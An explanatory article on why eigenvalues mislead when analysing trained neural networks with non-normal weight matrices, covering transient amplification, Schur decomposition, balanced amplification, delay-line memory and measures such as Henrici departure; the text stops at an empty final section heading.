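# Eigenvalue analysis of trained neural networks whose weight matrices are non-normal

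## What does it mean to read a network through its eigenvalues, and when is that exact?

Eigenvalue analysis of a neural network treats one step of the network's computation as multiplication by a matrix, and uses the matrix's eigenvalues to predict how the network's internal state will develop over many steps. Machine-learning researchers apply it to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and carry a state forward, and to residual networks, in which every layer adds its output to a running vector. Transformers, the architecture of today's large language models, are residual networks. The predictions are exact when the matrix is normal, but most matrices in trained networks are non-normal.

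### The matrix behind one step

The simplest recurrent network is h(t+1) = W h(t), where h(t) is the state at step t, a list of n numbers, and W is an n-by-n matrix of weights. After k steps the state is Wᵏh(0), so what the network retains of its starting state depends on the powers of W.

Recurrent networks used in practice also take inputs and apply a nonlinear function, for example h(t+1) = tanh(W h(t) + input), so no single matrix describes a step. Researchers instead pick a state and follow a small change δ around it. To first order, one step turns δ into Jδ, where the Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of each unit's next value with respect to each unit's present value. For the tanh network, J is W with each row multiplied by the slope of tanh at that unit, so J depends on the state. Many studies therefore compute J at a fixed point, a state that the network maps to itself, because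 the same J then applies at every step.

A residual network has this form, with depth in place of time. A layer turns h into h + f(h). *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) uses each layer's Jacobian as its local linear description. That Jacobian is the identity matrix plus J_f, the Jacobian of f. As *Chaos in reason* (2026) points out, adding the identity increases every eigenvalue by exactly 1. Its effect on the length of the output depends on the direction of the input perturbation δ, because the squared length contains a cross term, 2δᵀJ_fδ.

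### Eigenvalues and singular values

A number λ is an eigenvalue of W, with right eigenvector v, if Wv = λv. Applying W k times therefore multiplies v by λᵏ. Eigenvalues can be complex, and if W is real, the complex ones come in conjugate pairs. The spectral radius ρ(W) is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue.

Each eigenvalue also has a left eigenvector w, which satisfies wᵀW = λwᵀ. If W has n independent right eigenvectors, any state is a weighted sum of them, h = c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ. The weights are cᵢ = wᵢᵀh when each wᵢ is scaled so that wᵢᵀvᵢ = 1. The right eigenvector vᵢ is therefore the pattern of mode i, and the left eigenvector wᵢ determines how strongly an input excites that mode.

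Singular values describe how a matrix stretches vectors. In *Non-Hermitian Physics*, a review of the relevant linear algebra and its uses, Ashida, Gong and Ueda (2020) explain that every matrix amounts to a rotation, a scaling along perpendicular axes and another rotation (counting reflections as rotations). The scaling factors are the singular values. Only the scaling changes lengths, so the largest singular value is the most that W can stretch any vector in one application, which is called the operator norm, ‖W‖. The spectral radius ρ(W) never exceeds ‖W‖, and it equals the limit of ‖Wᵏ‖ to the power 1/k as k goes to infinity. The norm therefore gives the maximum stretch in one step and the spectral radius gives the long-run growth rate of ‖Wᵏ‖, but neither determines what happens at the steps in between.

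As an example used again below, let A have rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.5). Its eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.5, while its singular values are about 1.40 and 0.32. The right eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (1, −0.4), which point in nearly the same direction. The input (0, 1) is perpendicular to the first eigenvector but still excites it with weight 2.5, because (0, 1) = 2.5 × (1, 0) − 2.5 × (1, −0.4). The dot product of the input with the left eigenvector for 0.9, (1, 2.5), gives that weight directly.

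### Four things people read from eigenvalues

*Stability and memory time.* Every state eventually decays to zero if ρ(W) is below 1, and some states grow without limit if it is above 1. The size of an eigenvalue also gives a time scale. For the one-dimensional case x(t+1) = ρx(t), *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) defines this as −1/log ρ, the number of steps the state takes to shrink by a factor of e. It is about 9.5 steps for ρ = 0.9 and 99.5 for ρ = 0.99. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) applies the formula to a whole network, using the largest stable eigenvalue of the Jacobian at a fixed point, and compares the result with the slowest time constant built into any single neuron. For echo state networks, whose recurrent weights stay fixed while only the output layer learns, *Echo State Networks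 as State-Space Models* (2025) gives a memory length that grows as 1/(1 − ρ) as ρ approaches 1.

The same reading can describe a learned solution. *Weight-Space Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) reports that most eigenvalues of a trained transition matrix lie on the unit circle and treats this as evidence of long-term memory. In *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, Gu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained networks to hold an angle in memory through a delay and found Jacobian eigenvalues clustered near 0 and near 1, with a gap between. They interpret the cluster near 0 as fast removal of irrelevant activity and the cluster near 1 as slow maintenance of the angle. *Eigenvalues as a Metric for Memory Dynamics in Sequence Models* (2025) proposes eigenvalue spectra as a common measure of memory for state-space models (a family of recurrent models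 with a linear state update) and for attention.

After finding an important eigenvalue, researchers often describe its mode by the units with large entries in the right eigenvector. This omits how strongly the input drives the mode, which depends on the left eigenvector. The echo state paper measures a mode's importance to the output by multiplying that factor by how strongly the output layer weights the right eigenvector.

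Papers also use the word "mode" in different senses. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses it for left singular vectors, in a network trained to keep track of a location. These modes are perpendicular but drive one another. The leading two track the location and the later ones correct them. Cutting the corrections to either leading mode quickly brought reward on trials without cues to 0%. Eigenvector modes each evolve without influence from the others, but they need not be perpendicular. One can choose modes that are both perpendicular and free of mutual influence only when the matrix is normal.

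Some researchers use eigenvalues to label what a matrix does. In the Transformer Circuits Thread article series, Elhage and colleagues (2021) studied attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. Each head has a matrix that describes how attending to a token (a word or piece of a word) changes the scores of possible next tokens. A positive eigenvalue means that some weighted combination of tokens raises its own score, so they took mostly positive eigenvalues as a sign of copying. They warned that this sign is not proof, because eigenvectors need not be orthogonal. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) applied the same idea to a two-head model with a vocabulary of eight tokens. Adhikari described one head as a "copying or passthrough" head. The other had half its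 eigenvalues real and positive and half complex with negative real parts, which Adhikari read as copying in some dimensions and rotation with inversion in others.

Fernando and Guitchounts also describe each complex pair of eigenvalues as a plane that a network layer rotates while stretching or shrinking it. They found that about 98% of the eigenvalues of the average layer Jacobians in three large language models come in such pairs. They note that singular values would miss the rotation because they discard the angle.

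If μ is an eigenvalue of the Jacobian of f, the layer h + f(h) multiplies the corresponding mode by 1 + μ, and n identical layers multiply it by (1 + μ)ⁿ. *Relevant and Irrelevant* (Haggi-Mani and Rish, 2026) uses this formula to sort the directions of a residual network's state into those that fade with depth and those that persist or grow. For example, a mode with μ = −0.1 keeps 53% of its size after six layers, while a mode with μ = −1 vanishes after one.

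### Normal matrices

A matrix W is normal if it commutes with its conjugate transpose W† (the ordinary transpose Wᵀ if W is real), so that W†W = WW†. Caravelli (2025), in *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems*, gives the equivalent condition W = UΛU†, where Λ is a diagonal matrix of eigenvalues and U is unitary, meaning that its columns are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The columns of U are the eigenvectors of W. The left and right eigenvectors of a normal matrix are the same up to complex conjugation, so the vector that describes a mode's pattern can also be used to measure how strongly that mode is present.

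Symmetric matrices (W = Wᵀ) are normal and have real eigenvalues. Antisymmetric matrices (W = −Wᵀ) are normal with purely imaginary eigenvalues, and orthogonal matrices (WᵀW = I) are normal with eigenvalues of absolute value 1. Diagonal matrices are also normal, and their eigenvalues are their diagonal entries. The matrix with rows (a, −b) and (b, a), which combines a rotation with a change of scale, is normal for all real a and b but usually belongs to none of these classes.

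For any normal matrix, ‖Wᵏ‖ = ρ(W)ᵏ. The proof takes three steps.

1. Write Wᵏ as UΛU† · UΛU† · … · UΛU†. Every inner U†U is the identity, so Wᵏ = UΛᵏU†.
2. Multiplying by U or U† leaves the length of every vector unchanged, so ‖Wᵏ‖ = ‖Λᵏ‖.
3. Λᵏ is diagonal with entries λᵢᵏ, so the most it can stretch a vector is the largest |λᵢ|ᵏ, which is ρ(W)ᵏ.

With k = 1, this makes the operator norm equal to the spectral radius. More generally, Ashida and colleagues show that all the singular values of a normal matrix are the absolute values of its eigenvalues.

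When the weight matrix is normal, these readings are exact. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the state after k steps is the sum of |λᵢ|²ᵏ|cᵢ|² over the modes, so each mode fades or grows at its own rate and the state's length never exceeds ρᵏ times its initial length. A complex pair of eigenvalues corresponds to a rotation with uniform scaling. If all eigenvalues are positive, then hᵀWh, which equals the sum of λᵢ|cᵢ|², is positive for every nonzero real h. Taking h to be the one-hot vector for a single token shows that each token raises its own score, so the copying interpretation also holds.

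The theorem covers powers of a single matrix, but a network may apply a different matrix at each step. If all of these matrices are normal, the norm of their product is at most the product of their spectral radii, so hidden growth is still impossible. However, the two quantities can differ, and the product need not be normal. Eigenvalues still describe the state update exactly in Mamba, a widely used state-space model. *SpectralGuard* (2026) explains that Mamba's state matrix is diagonal by design and that only the values of its entries change from token to token. Products of diagonal matrices are diagonal, so the diagonal entries give the rate at which each entry of the state retains its memory. This guarantee doesn't extend to the surrounding layers. In a tanh network, even a symmetric weight matrix doesn't guarantee this exactness, because multiplying its rows by different tanh slopes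 generally destroys normality.

### The step that fails

Suppose W has a full set of eigenvectors that are not perpendicular. Then W = VΛV⁻¹, with the eigenvectors as the columns of V, and the first step of the proof goes through unchanged: Wᵏ = VΛᵏV⁻¹. The second step breaks. V and V⁻¹ do change lengths, and what remains is a range:

ρ(W)ᵏ ≤ ‖Wᵏ‖ ≤ ‖V‖ ‖V⁻¹‖ ρ(W)ᵏ.

The factor ‖V‖ ‖V⁻¹‖ is the eigenvector condition number. It is 1 when the eigenvectors are orthonormal and large when some are nearly parallel. For the example matrix A, with eigenvectors scaled to length 1, it is about 5.2. Within the limit set by this factor, a signal can grow for a while even when every eigenvalue corresponds to decay. This growth is called transient amplification. Some matrices have too few independent eigenvectors to form V at all. Ashida and colleagues give the simplest example, a two-by-two matrix with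 the same number twice on the diagonal and a 1 above it, whose eigenvectors all lie along one line.

The gap is easy to overlook because it can be included in a constant. The echo state paper bounds ‖Aᵏ‖ by cρᵏ "for some c ≥ 1" and computes its memory length from ρ, leaving out c. This constant is 1 for a normal matrix but may be large for a non-normal one.

Errors in mode weights have the same cause. In an appendix, Haggi-Mani and Rish compute the weight of each mode in a disturbance as the inner product of the disturbance with the mode's right eigenvector, which is correct if the eigenvectors are orthonormal. For A and the input (0, 1), this formula gives the slower mode a weight of 0, but the true weight is 2.5.

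Eigenvalues can also mislead about rotation. The matrix with rows (0, 4) and (−0.25, 0) has eigenvalues i and −i, the same as a quarter-turn rotation. It sends (0, 1) to (4, 0), then to (0, −1), then to (−4, 0). The state moves around an ellipse four times as long as it is wide, and its length quadruples in the first step.

### Heavy-tailed weight spectra are something else

A separate and well-known body of work also uses the terms "eigenvalues" and "spectra" for trained weight matrices. It grew out of *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), in which Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney found that layers in many trained networks have heavy-tailed spectra. In such a spectrum, a few values are far larger than a random matrix would produce, and their distribution follows a power law. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) reports these tails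 in nearly all large pre-trained networks and links smaller power-law exponents to better performance on new data.

The eigenvalues here are those of WᵀW, not W. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) states that, up to a scale factor, they are the squared singular values of W. Since WᵀW is symmetric, it is normal for any W, and its eigenvectors are orthogonal even when those of W are not. The method also works when W is not square and so has no eigenvalues of its own. Ashida and colleagues prove that adding a matrix E to W changes each singular value by at most ‖E‖, a guarantee that does not hold for the eigenvalues of a non-normal matrix.

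However, singular values do not determine what happens when a network applies W repeatedly. The matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 0) and the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) both have singular values 2 and 0, but the first doubles the vector (1, 0) at every step, while the second turns every vector into zero within two steps.

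## How can a signal grow when every eigenvalue says it decays?

A state's length depends on how large its modes are and how they add up. When eigenvectors are nearly parallel, two large modes can almost cancel. If they then decay at different rates, they stop cancelling and the state grows, even though every mode is shrinking.

### A two-by-two example

From here on, let A be the matrix with rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.8), a more strongly non-normal version of the earlier example. Its eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.8, so every state eventually decays to zero. One step turns the state (x, y) into (0.9x + 5y, 0.8y). The second component shrinks by a fifth at each step and adds five times its previous value to the first, while the first has no effect on the second.

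The powers of A have a closed form. Aᵏ has rows (0.9ᵏ, 50(0.9ᵏ − 0.8ᵏ)) and (0, 0.8ᵏ). To derive the top-right entry, start from the state (0, 1) and follow the signal as it crosses from the second component to the first. If it spends j steps in the second component, it shrinks to 0.8ʲ. It then crosses over, which multiplies it by 5, and shrinks by 0.9 at each of the remaining k − 1 − j steps. Adding up all possible crossing times gives a geometric series:

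5(0.9ᵏ⁻¹ + 0.9ᵏ⁻² × 0.8 + … + 0.8ᵏ⁻¹) = 5(0.9ᵏ − 0.8ᵏ)/(0.9 − 0.8) = 50(0.9ᵏ − 0.8ᵏ).

At step 6 the series has six terms, ranging from 2.95 down to 1.64, which add up to about 13.5. Every term shrinks at each step, but each step also adds a new term. After step 6 the new term is too small to offset the shrinkage, so the sum falls.

The normal matrix with 0.9 and 0.8 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has the same eigenvalues. The table compares the most that each matrix can stretch an input after k steps.

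| Step k | A | Normal matrix with the same eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.14 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 8.56 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 12.3 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 13.5 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 12.1 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 5.50 | 0.12 |
| 30 | 2.06 | 0.04 |
| 38 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

The largest factor by which A can amplify a signal stays above 1 through step 37 and falls below 1 at step 38. By step 30, this factor is already shrinking by almost exactly 10% per step, which is the long-run rate the eigenvalues give.

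### Two large modes that nearly cancel

The right eigenvectors of A are (1, 0), for the eigenvalue 0.9, and (50, −1), for 0.8. They lie about 1.1 degrees apart. To write the input (0, 1) in terms of two such similar vectors takes a lot of each:

(0, 1) = 50 × (1, 0) − (50, −1).

An input of length 1 is therefore the difference of two vectors of length about 50. After k steps, the first has shrunk to 0.9ᵏ of its original length and the second to 0.8ᵏ. At step 6, their lengths are 26.6 and 13.1. Each mode has decayed at the rate set by its eigenvalue, but the difference between them has grown from length 1 to 13.5.

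*Coding with transient trajectories in recurrent neural networks* (Bondanelli and Ostojic, 2018) gives a formula for this effect. The squared length of the state is the sum of the squared sizes of the modes plus a cross term for each pair, proportional to the dot product of the two eigenvectors. For A and the input (0, 1), the squared length starts at 2500 + 2501 − 5000 = 1. By step 6 it is 706 + 172 − 697 = 181, which gives a length of 13.5. The negative cross term shrinks by a factor of 0.72 per step, while the square of the slower mode shrinks only by 0.81, so the cross term soon becomes too small to offset it. Perpendicular eigenvectors have no cross terms, which is why a stable normal matrix never produces growth.

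A large weight on a mode is therefore poor evidence that the state contains much of that pattern. In this example, both modes start with weights of magnitude about 50, although the state has length 1.

Some non-normal matrices never amplify anything. Repeatedly applying a matrix W can lengthen a state only if the operator norm ‖W‖ exceeds 1, and in that case some input grows at the first step. Replacing the 5 in A with a smaller positive number keeps the matrix non-normal, but no input can grow once that number falls below about 0.26.

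Bondanelli and Ostojic make the same point for networks that run in continuous time, where each unit's activity decays towards zero while the other units drive it. Such a network is stable if every eigenvalue of its weight matrix J has a real part below 1. It can amplify some input if and only if the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part, (J + Jᵀ)/2, is above 1. They apply this test to large random matrices whose eigenvalues fill a disc of radius g. These matrices are non-normal for every g, but the networks are both stable and able to amplify only when g is between about 0.71 and 1.

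### Which input excites a mode

The left eigenvector of A for the eigenvalue 0.9 is (1, 50), so the input (0, 1) excites the slow mode 50 times as strongly as the input (1, 0) does, even though (1, 0) is the mode's own pattern and (0, 1) is perpendicular to it.

The input of length 1 that most excites the slow mode points along the left eigenvector, approximately (0.02, 1), which is 89 degrees from the mode's own pattern. In the long run, it leaves 50 times as much activity in the mode as an input of length 1 along that pattern would. This activity is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, so it takes 37 steps to shrink by a factor of 50, which accounts for the time A takes to bring the signal back to its original size.

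For any matrix with distinct eigenvalues, the best input excites a mode 1/cos θ times as strongly as the mode's own pattern of the same size, where θ is the angle between the mode's left and right eigenvectors. In a normal matrix θ = 0, so the best input for each mode is the mode's own pattern.

The left eigenvector identifies the input with the most lasting effect on one mode. An experimenter may instead want the input that produces the largest total response after a chosen number of steps, k. Bondanelli and Ostojic find this input from the singular value decomposition of the matrix that maps the starting state to the state at step k, which for A is Aᵏ. The first right singular vector is the best input, the first left singular vector is the direction of the resulting state, and the largest singular value is the gain. After six steps, A turns an input close to (0.04, 1) into a state close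 to 13.5 × (1, 0.02), about 87 degrees away. The pattern a network amplifies can therefore look quite unlike the resulting activity, and searching the right eigenvectors would not find this input or its gain.

### The Schur decomposition

Nearly parallel eigenvectors make awkward coordinates because their large weights mostly cancel. The Schur decomposition uses perpendicular patterns instead. Christodoulou, Vogels and Agnes (2022), in *Regimes and mechanisms of transient amplification in abstract and biological neural networks*, write it as

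W = U(Λ + T)U†.

This is the formula for a normal matrix, UΛU†, with a matrix T added to Λ that has nonzero entries only above the diagonal. The columns of U are still perpendicular patterns of length 1, but they need not all be eigenvectors. If W is real, complex numbers can be avoided by giving each complex pair of eigenvalues a two-by-two block in Λ. Every square matrix has a Schur decomposition, including those with too few eigenvectors to span the space.

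The entry of T in row i and column j is how strongly pattern j drives pattern i. Entries can be nonzero only where j is greater than i, so each pattern can drive only patterns earlier in the list. A signal therefore moves one way along the list, while each pattern also decays or persists according to its own eigenvalue. T is the feedforward part of the weight matrix, and it is zero exactly when the weight matrix is normal.

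A is already in Schur form. Its patterns are the two components of the state, and its feedforward part is the single number 5. In most networks the feedforward chain is harder to see. Consider the weight matrix with rows (3.35, −2.45) and (2.55, −1.65). Each of the two units drives both itself and the other, so the wiring diagram has loops. But the pattern (1, −1)/√2 drives the pattern (1, 1)/√2 with strength 5, and the second pattern doesn't drive the first. Their decay factors are 0.8 and 0.9, respectively. This matrix is A in rotated coordinates, so it has the same eigenvalues and the same growth to 13.5.

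*Extracting functionally feedforward networks from a population of spiking neurons* (2012) applies the Schur decomposition to estimated connections between neurons because an eigenvalue decomposition can identify modes that sustain themselves but cannot show one pattern driving another.

As *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* (2025) notes, listing the eigenvalues in a different order changes the patterns and the individual links, so the chain is not unique. For A, listing 0.8 first turns both patterns by 1.1 degrees and leaves the link at strength 5. In larger matrices, reordering can change individual links substantially, so a claim that one pattern drives another depends on the chosen order. The sum of the squared entries of T is the same in every order.

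The amount of growth depends on how widely the eigenvalues spread in the complex plane, as well as on the size of T. Christodoulou and colleagues varied this spread in continuous-time networks of 200 units, keeping the feedforward part the same and the largest real part near the same limit. When the real and imaginary parts each spread over a range of 10, the network amplified only 2 of 200 perpendicular starting states by at least 50%. When both ranges were 1, it amplified almost half of them by that much, and the largest response reached about 100,000 times the starting size.

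In the two-by-two case with eigenvalues a and b and a link of strength 5, the top-right entry of the k-th power is 5(aᵏ − bᵏ)/(a − b). With a = 0.9, changing b from 0.8 to −0.8 leaves the spectral radius and the feedforward part unchanged, but the peak of this entry drops from 13.5 to 5 because contributions that cross the link at successive steps now have opposite signs. If both eigenvalues are 0.9, all contributions add and the peak rises to 19.4. Eigenvalues therefore affect the size of the transient as well as the eventual decay, but predicting that size also requires the feedforward part.

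Christodoulou and colleagues also found that networks that strongly amplified many different inputs sent them into the same few dimensions, so the responses were large but less varied.

### Fluid flows and balanced amplification

Much of this analysis comes from fluid mechanics, where eigenvalues gave wrong predictions. Researchers usually described small disturbances of a smooth flow with a linear equation and looked for a growing eigenmode. *Hydrodynamic Stability Without Eigenvalues* (Trefethen, Trefethen and colleagues, 1993) compared this method's predictions with experiments on two flows. The Reynolds number R measures how strongly a fluid's motion dominates its viscosity. For Poiseuille flow, which runs between two stationary plates, the eigenvalues predict instability at R = 5772, but experimenters had seen turbulence at about 1000. For Couette flow, which runs between plates that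 slide past each other, the eigenvalues predict stability at every R, but experimenters had seen turbulence at about 350.

The usual explanation was that the linear equation left out too much. Trefethen and colleagues argued that the equation was adequate and that the mistake was judging it by its eigenvalues. They pointed out that eigenvalue predictions match experiments on a fluid layer heated from below, where the linear problem is normal, whereas the problems for Poiseuille and Couette flow are very far from normal.

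The growth comes from a short feedforward chain. A weak vortex aligned with the flow carries slow fluid into fast regions and fast fluid into slow ones, which leaves long streaks of unusually fast or slow fluid. In the linear equation the streaks do not renew the vortex, so viscosity eventually removes both. For Poiseuille flow at R = 5000, where every mode decays, Trefethen and colleagues used the calculation that gives the flow's pseudospectra to find that continual forcing can produce a response about 80,000 times as large as the forcing. A single disturbance without further forcing grows by a factor of about 70 in amplitude.

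Researchers had known for a century that such growth was possible, but not that it could be so large. Trefethen (1999), writing about flow in pipes, credited the new view to four papers published between 1988 and 1993, ending with *Hydrodynamic Stability Without Eigenvalues*.

Linear growth eventually ends, so it cannot explain lasting turbulence without nonlinearity. Trefethen and colleagues used a two-variable model to illustrate how the two might combine. Its linear part resembles A, and its nonlinear part only rotates the state, adding no energy. For R = 25, the linear part alone can amplify a disturbance about sixfold. With the rotation included, a disturbance with a starting size of 0.0004 still decayed, but one starting at 0.0005 grew to about 1. Linear growth carries the state into a pattern that no longer excites growth, and the rotation returns some of it to the pattern that does.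 Each doubling of R made the threshold for this sustained growth about eight times smaller. They conjectured that real flows become turbulent in a similar way.

Neuroscientists later described an analogous chain in the cortex, where some neurons excite their targets and others inhibit them. Similarly, in the rotated version of A, the first unit excites both units and the second inhibits both. When the two are equally active, strong excitation and strong inhibition nearly cancel. A small excess of excitation over inhibition, the pattern (1, −1), produces a large rise in both. Murphy and Miller named this mechanism balanced amplification in 2009.

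Bondanelli and Ostojic analyse a version of the Murphy and Miller model in which every excitatory connection has weight w and every inhibitory one −kw, with k slightly above 1. The eigenvalues are 0 and −(k − 1)w, so neither indicates self-sustaining activity. The link from the difference pattern to the sum pattern has strength (k + 1)w. With w = 4 and k = 1.1, the eigenvalues are 0 and −0.4, and the link has strength 8.4. Amplification requires w above roughly 1.

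Non-normal amplification can be fast. A single mode with eigenvalue 0.9 amplifies a constant input by 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, but it takes tens of steps to approach that level and as long to fade after the input stops. The matrix with rows (0, 10) and (0, 0) turns the input (0, 1) into (10, 0) in one step and into (0, 0) in the next. *Active filtering*, a 2025 review of circuits in sensory cortex, connects balanced amplification with the speed of cortical responses, which begin when a stimulus does and end within a few tens of milliseconds of its removal.

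### A delay line

A longer chain can store a signal as well as enlarge it. In one such chain, each of n units passes its value to the next at every step, and the last unit's value drops out. The matrix has ones just above the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Because it is triangular with a zero diagonal, all n eigenvalues are 0.

If a new input enters the first unit in the chain at every step, this network's state always contains the last n inputs unchanged, one per unit. The norm of the matrix's k-th power is 1 for every k below n and 0 from then on. But the formula −1/log ρ, which converts the spectral radius ρ into a memory time, gives zero. Examining the modes doesn't correct this result, because the matrix has only one independent eigenvector, whatever n is.

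If each link also doubles the signal, the eigenvalues are still all 0. In a chain of ten units, the signal then grows by a factor of 512 over nine steps and becomes zero at the tenth.

Goldman developed this idea as a theory of short-term memory in *Memory without feedback in a neural network* (2009). Earlier work had suggested that neurons need positive feedback to stay active after a stimulus ends. Goldman showed that a chain of network states could sustain this activity instead, in networks wired as a chain and in recurrent networks where the chain is hidden, as in a rotated Schur form. Such networks can also integrate their input. In the delay line, the total activity of all n units is the sum of the last n inputs. A network that integrates through feedback needs an eigenvalue of 1 and gradually forgets if the eigenvalue is slightly lower. The delay line does not need that tuning, but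 its memory lasts at most n steps. Neuroscientists still use both accounts. Ritter and Chadwick (2026), for example, contrast models that hold a memory in a stable state with models that hold it in a sequence of activity.

Noise makes the choice of matrix matter more. *Memory traces in dynamical systems* (Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky, 2008) measures how clearly a linear network's noisy state reflects an input from k steps ago, relative to the clarity of the input itself. Adding this quantity over all past steps gives a total memory capacity. This total is exactly 1 for normal networks of any size and at most N for any network of N neurons, a limit that only networks with a hidden feedforward chain can reach.

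Slower decay doesn't increase a normal network's total memory, because it preserves old noise for longer along with old inputs. For example, if a single unit multiplies its state by a at each step, its memory of an input k steps back is (1 − a²)a²ᵏ. These values sum to 1 for every a between 0 and 1.

Every eigenvalue of a chain is 0 whatever the gain g of each link, but the chain's total capacity depends on g. An input that has crossed k links has power g²ᵏ, while the noise in the same unit has built up to 1 + g² + … + g²ᵏ. Total capacity is the ratio of signal power to noise power, summed over all units. In slides from a talk, Ganguli reported that as the number of units N increases, capacity levels off if g is below 1, grows as log N if g is 1, and grows in proportion to N if g is above 1. Links with a gain above 1 help because they amplify the signal before later noise is added. For 100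 units, the capacity is about 2.4 with a gain of 0.9, 5.2 with a gain of 1 and 75 with a gain of 2.

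## Which measures show what the eigenvalues leave out?

A trained matrix with hundreds of rows is too large to inspect by eye, so researchers use summary measures of what its eigenvalues leave out. The table gives the main measures for A, the matrix with rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.8), and for the normal matrix with the same eigenvalues.

| Measure | A | Normal matrix with the same eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
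| Henrici departure | 0.97 | 0 |
| Eigenvector condition number | 100 | 1 |
| Operator norm | 5.14 | 0.9 |
| Largest norm of any power, from the first on | 13.5 | 0.9 |
| Largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part | 3.35 | 0.9 |
| Smallest change that puts an eigenvalue on the unit circle | 0.004 | 0.1 |
| Kreiss constant | 8.6 | 1 |

A matrix can score high on one measure and low on another. All of the measures use the Euclidean length of a state, and their values can change in different coordinates.

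### Henrici departure

The squared entries of a matrix W add up to the squared absolute values of its eigenvalues plus the squared entries of its feedforward part T. The Henrici departure is the size of T relative to the size of W:

√(‖W‖_F² − Σ|λᵢ|²) / ‖W‖_F,

where ‖W‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries. For A, that sum is 26.45 and the squared eigenvalues add up to 1.45, so the departure is √(25/26.45), or 0.97. The calculation needs the eigenvalues but not the eigenvectors or the Schur form, and its cost grows as n³ for an n-by-n matrix.

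A departure from normality well above zero doesn't show that a network has learned anything, because random networks have one too. In the random networks that Bondanelli and Ostojic study, each of the N² entries has variance g²/N, so the squared entries add up to about Ng². The N eigenvalues spread evenly over a disc of radius g, where the average squared distance from the centre is g²/2, so their squared magnitudes add up to about Ng²/2. The feedforward part accounts for the other half of the total, so the departure is √½, or about 0.71, whatever the value of g.

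Training may also leave the departure from normality close to its initial value. In *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks*, Jarne (2020) trained 50-unit networks on four simple logic and memory tasks, starting from either Gaussian or orthogonal matrices. Among networks with the same kind of starting matrix, the Henrici values did not differ significantly between tasks.

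The departure is also a poor guide to amplification. Dividing every entry of A by 10 leaves the departure at 0.97, but the new matrix shortens every input. Ransford's *Pseudospectra and matrix behaviour* gives a 32-by-32 matrix with ones just above the diagonal, 1/4 just below it and zeros elsewhere. All its eigenvalues are real and smaller than 1 in absolute value. Its departure is only 0.73, about the same as that of a random matrix, but its 200th power can stretch an input about a million times.

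### Eigenvector condition number

The eigenvector condition number, κ = ‖V‖ ‖V⁻¹‖, is about 100 for A, so the earlier bound on powers becomes ‖Aᵏ‖ ≤ 100 × 0.9ᵏ.

This bound limits how long amplification can last, because it falls to 1 after log κ / log(1/ρ) steps, or about 44 for A. When ρ is close to 1, log(1/ρ) is close to 1 − ρ, so a simpler estimate is log κ / (1 − ρ), or 46 steps. Amplification by A actually lasts 38 steps. In *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics*, Ghosh (2026) gives a larger example with κ = 1,000 and ρ = 0.99, for which amplification could last about 700 steps.

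The bound is less accurate about the size of the growth. At step 6 it allows a factor of 53, but A reaches only 13.5. It also never guarantees growth. Ghosh states in one theorem that amplification is possible if and only if κρᵗ exceeds 1 for some step t, but this condition is necessary, not sufficient. The matrix with rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0, 0.8) meets it at the first step, with κ = 2.4, but never lengthens any input. The matrix with rows (0.9, 0.001) and (0, 0.9) has only one independent eigenvector, so κ is infinite, but it also shortens every input.

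Ghosh tested κ on the training process itself, using the matrix that describes how a small change in a network's parameters carries over from one training step to the next. The network had 241 parameters and was trained using gradient descent with momentum, at a learning rate high enough to cause instability. The loss spiked nine times between steps 15 and 95. κ was mostly between 50 and 500 during that period, and it settled between 10 and 30 after step 100. The spectral radius stayed between 1.00 and 1.04 throughout and did not distinguish the two phases.

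κ was less useful as an early warning. It did not predict the first two spikes, whereas an older criterion, based on the sharpest curvature of the loss, crossed its threshold at least 23 steps before each spike. The experiment suggests that κ can track how severe an instability is, but only one small network was tested.

Computing κ requires a full set of eigenvectors and again takes on the order of n³ operations. When κ is extremely large, rounding errors make the computed eigenvectors, and therefore the computed κ, unreliable.

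### Singular values of the powers

The operator norm ‖W‖ shows whether a repeated matrix can amplify at all, but little about what happens after the first step. Applying the one-step limit k times gives ‖Wᵏ‖ ≤ ‖W‖ᵏ, which for A at step 6 allows a factor of more than 18,000. Ransford's 32-by-32 matrix amplifies far more than A does, even though its operator norm is at most 1.25 (it is the sum of a part with norm 1 and a part with norm 1/4).

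The direct measure is the largest singular value of Wᵏ for each k of interest, as in the earlier calculation for A at step 6. One can compute it without forming Wᵏ by starting with a random vector, applying W k times and then its transpose k times, and repeating until the direction stops changing. Each round takes 2k matrix-vector products.

Anyone who computes the norms of a matrix's powers risks stopping too early. Ransford lists a norm of about 9 for the tenth power of the 32-by-32 matrix, 78 for the 20th and 4,442 for the 40th. The norm is still above 300 at the 2,000th power and falls to 0.04 by the 4,000th.

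The search for the peak can stop once ‖Wˡ‖ falls below 1 for some power l. Any later power is a product of copies of Wˡ and one power lower than l, so its norm cannot exceed the largest already found. For A, l = 38, so checking the first 38 powers proves that 13.5 is the peak. For a network that applies W for only ten steps, checking the first ten powers is enough.

These norms measure growth for the worst possible input, which the network may never receive. They also don't explain that growth, because they don't show which pattern drives which.

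### The symmetric-part test

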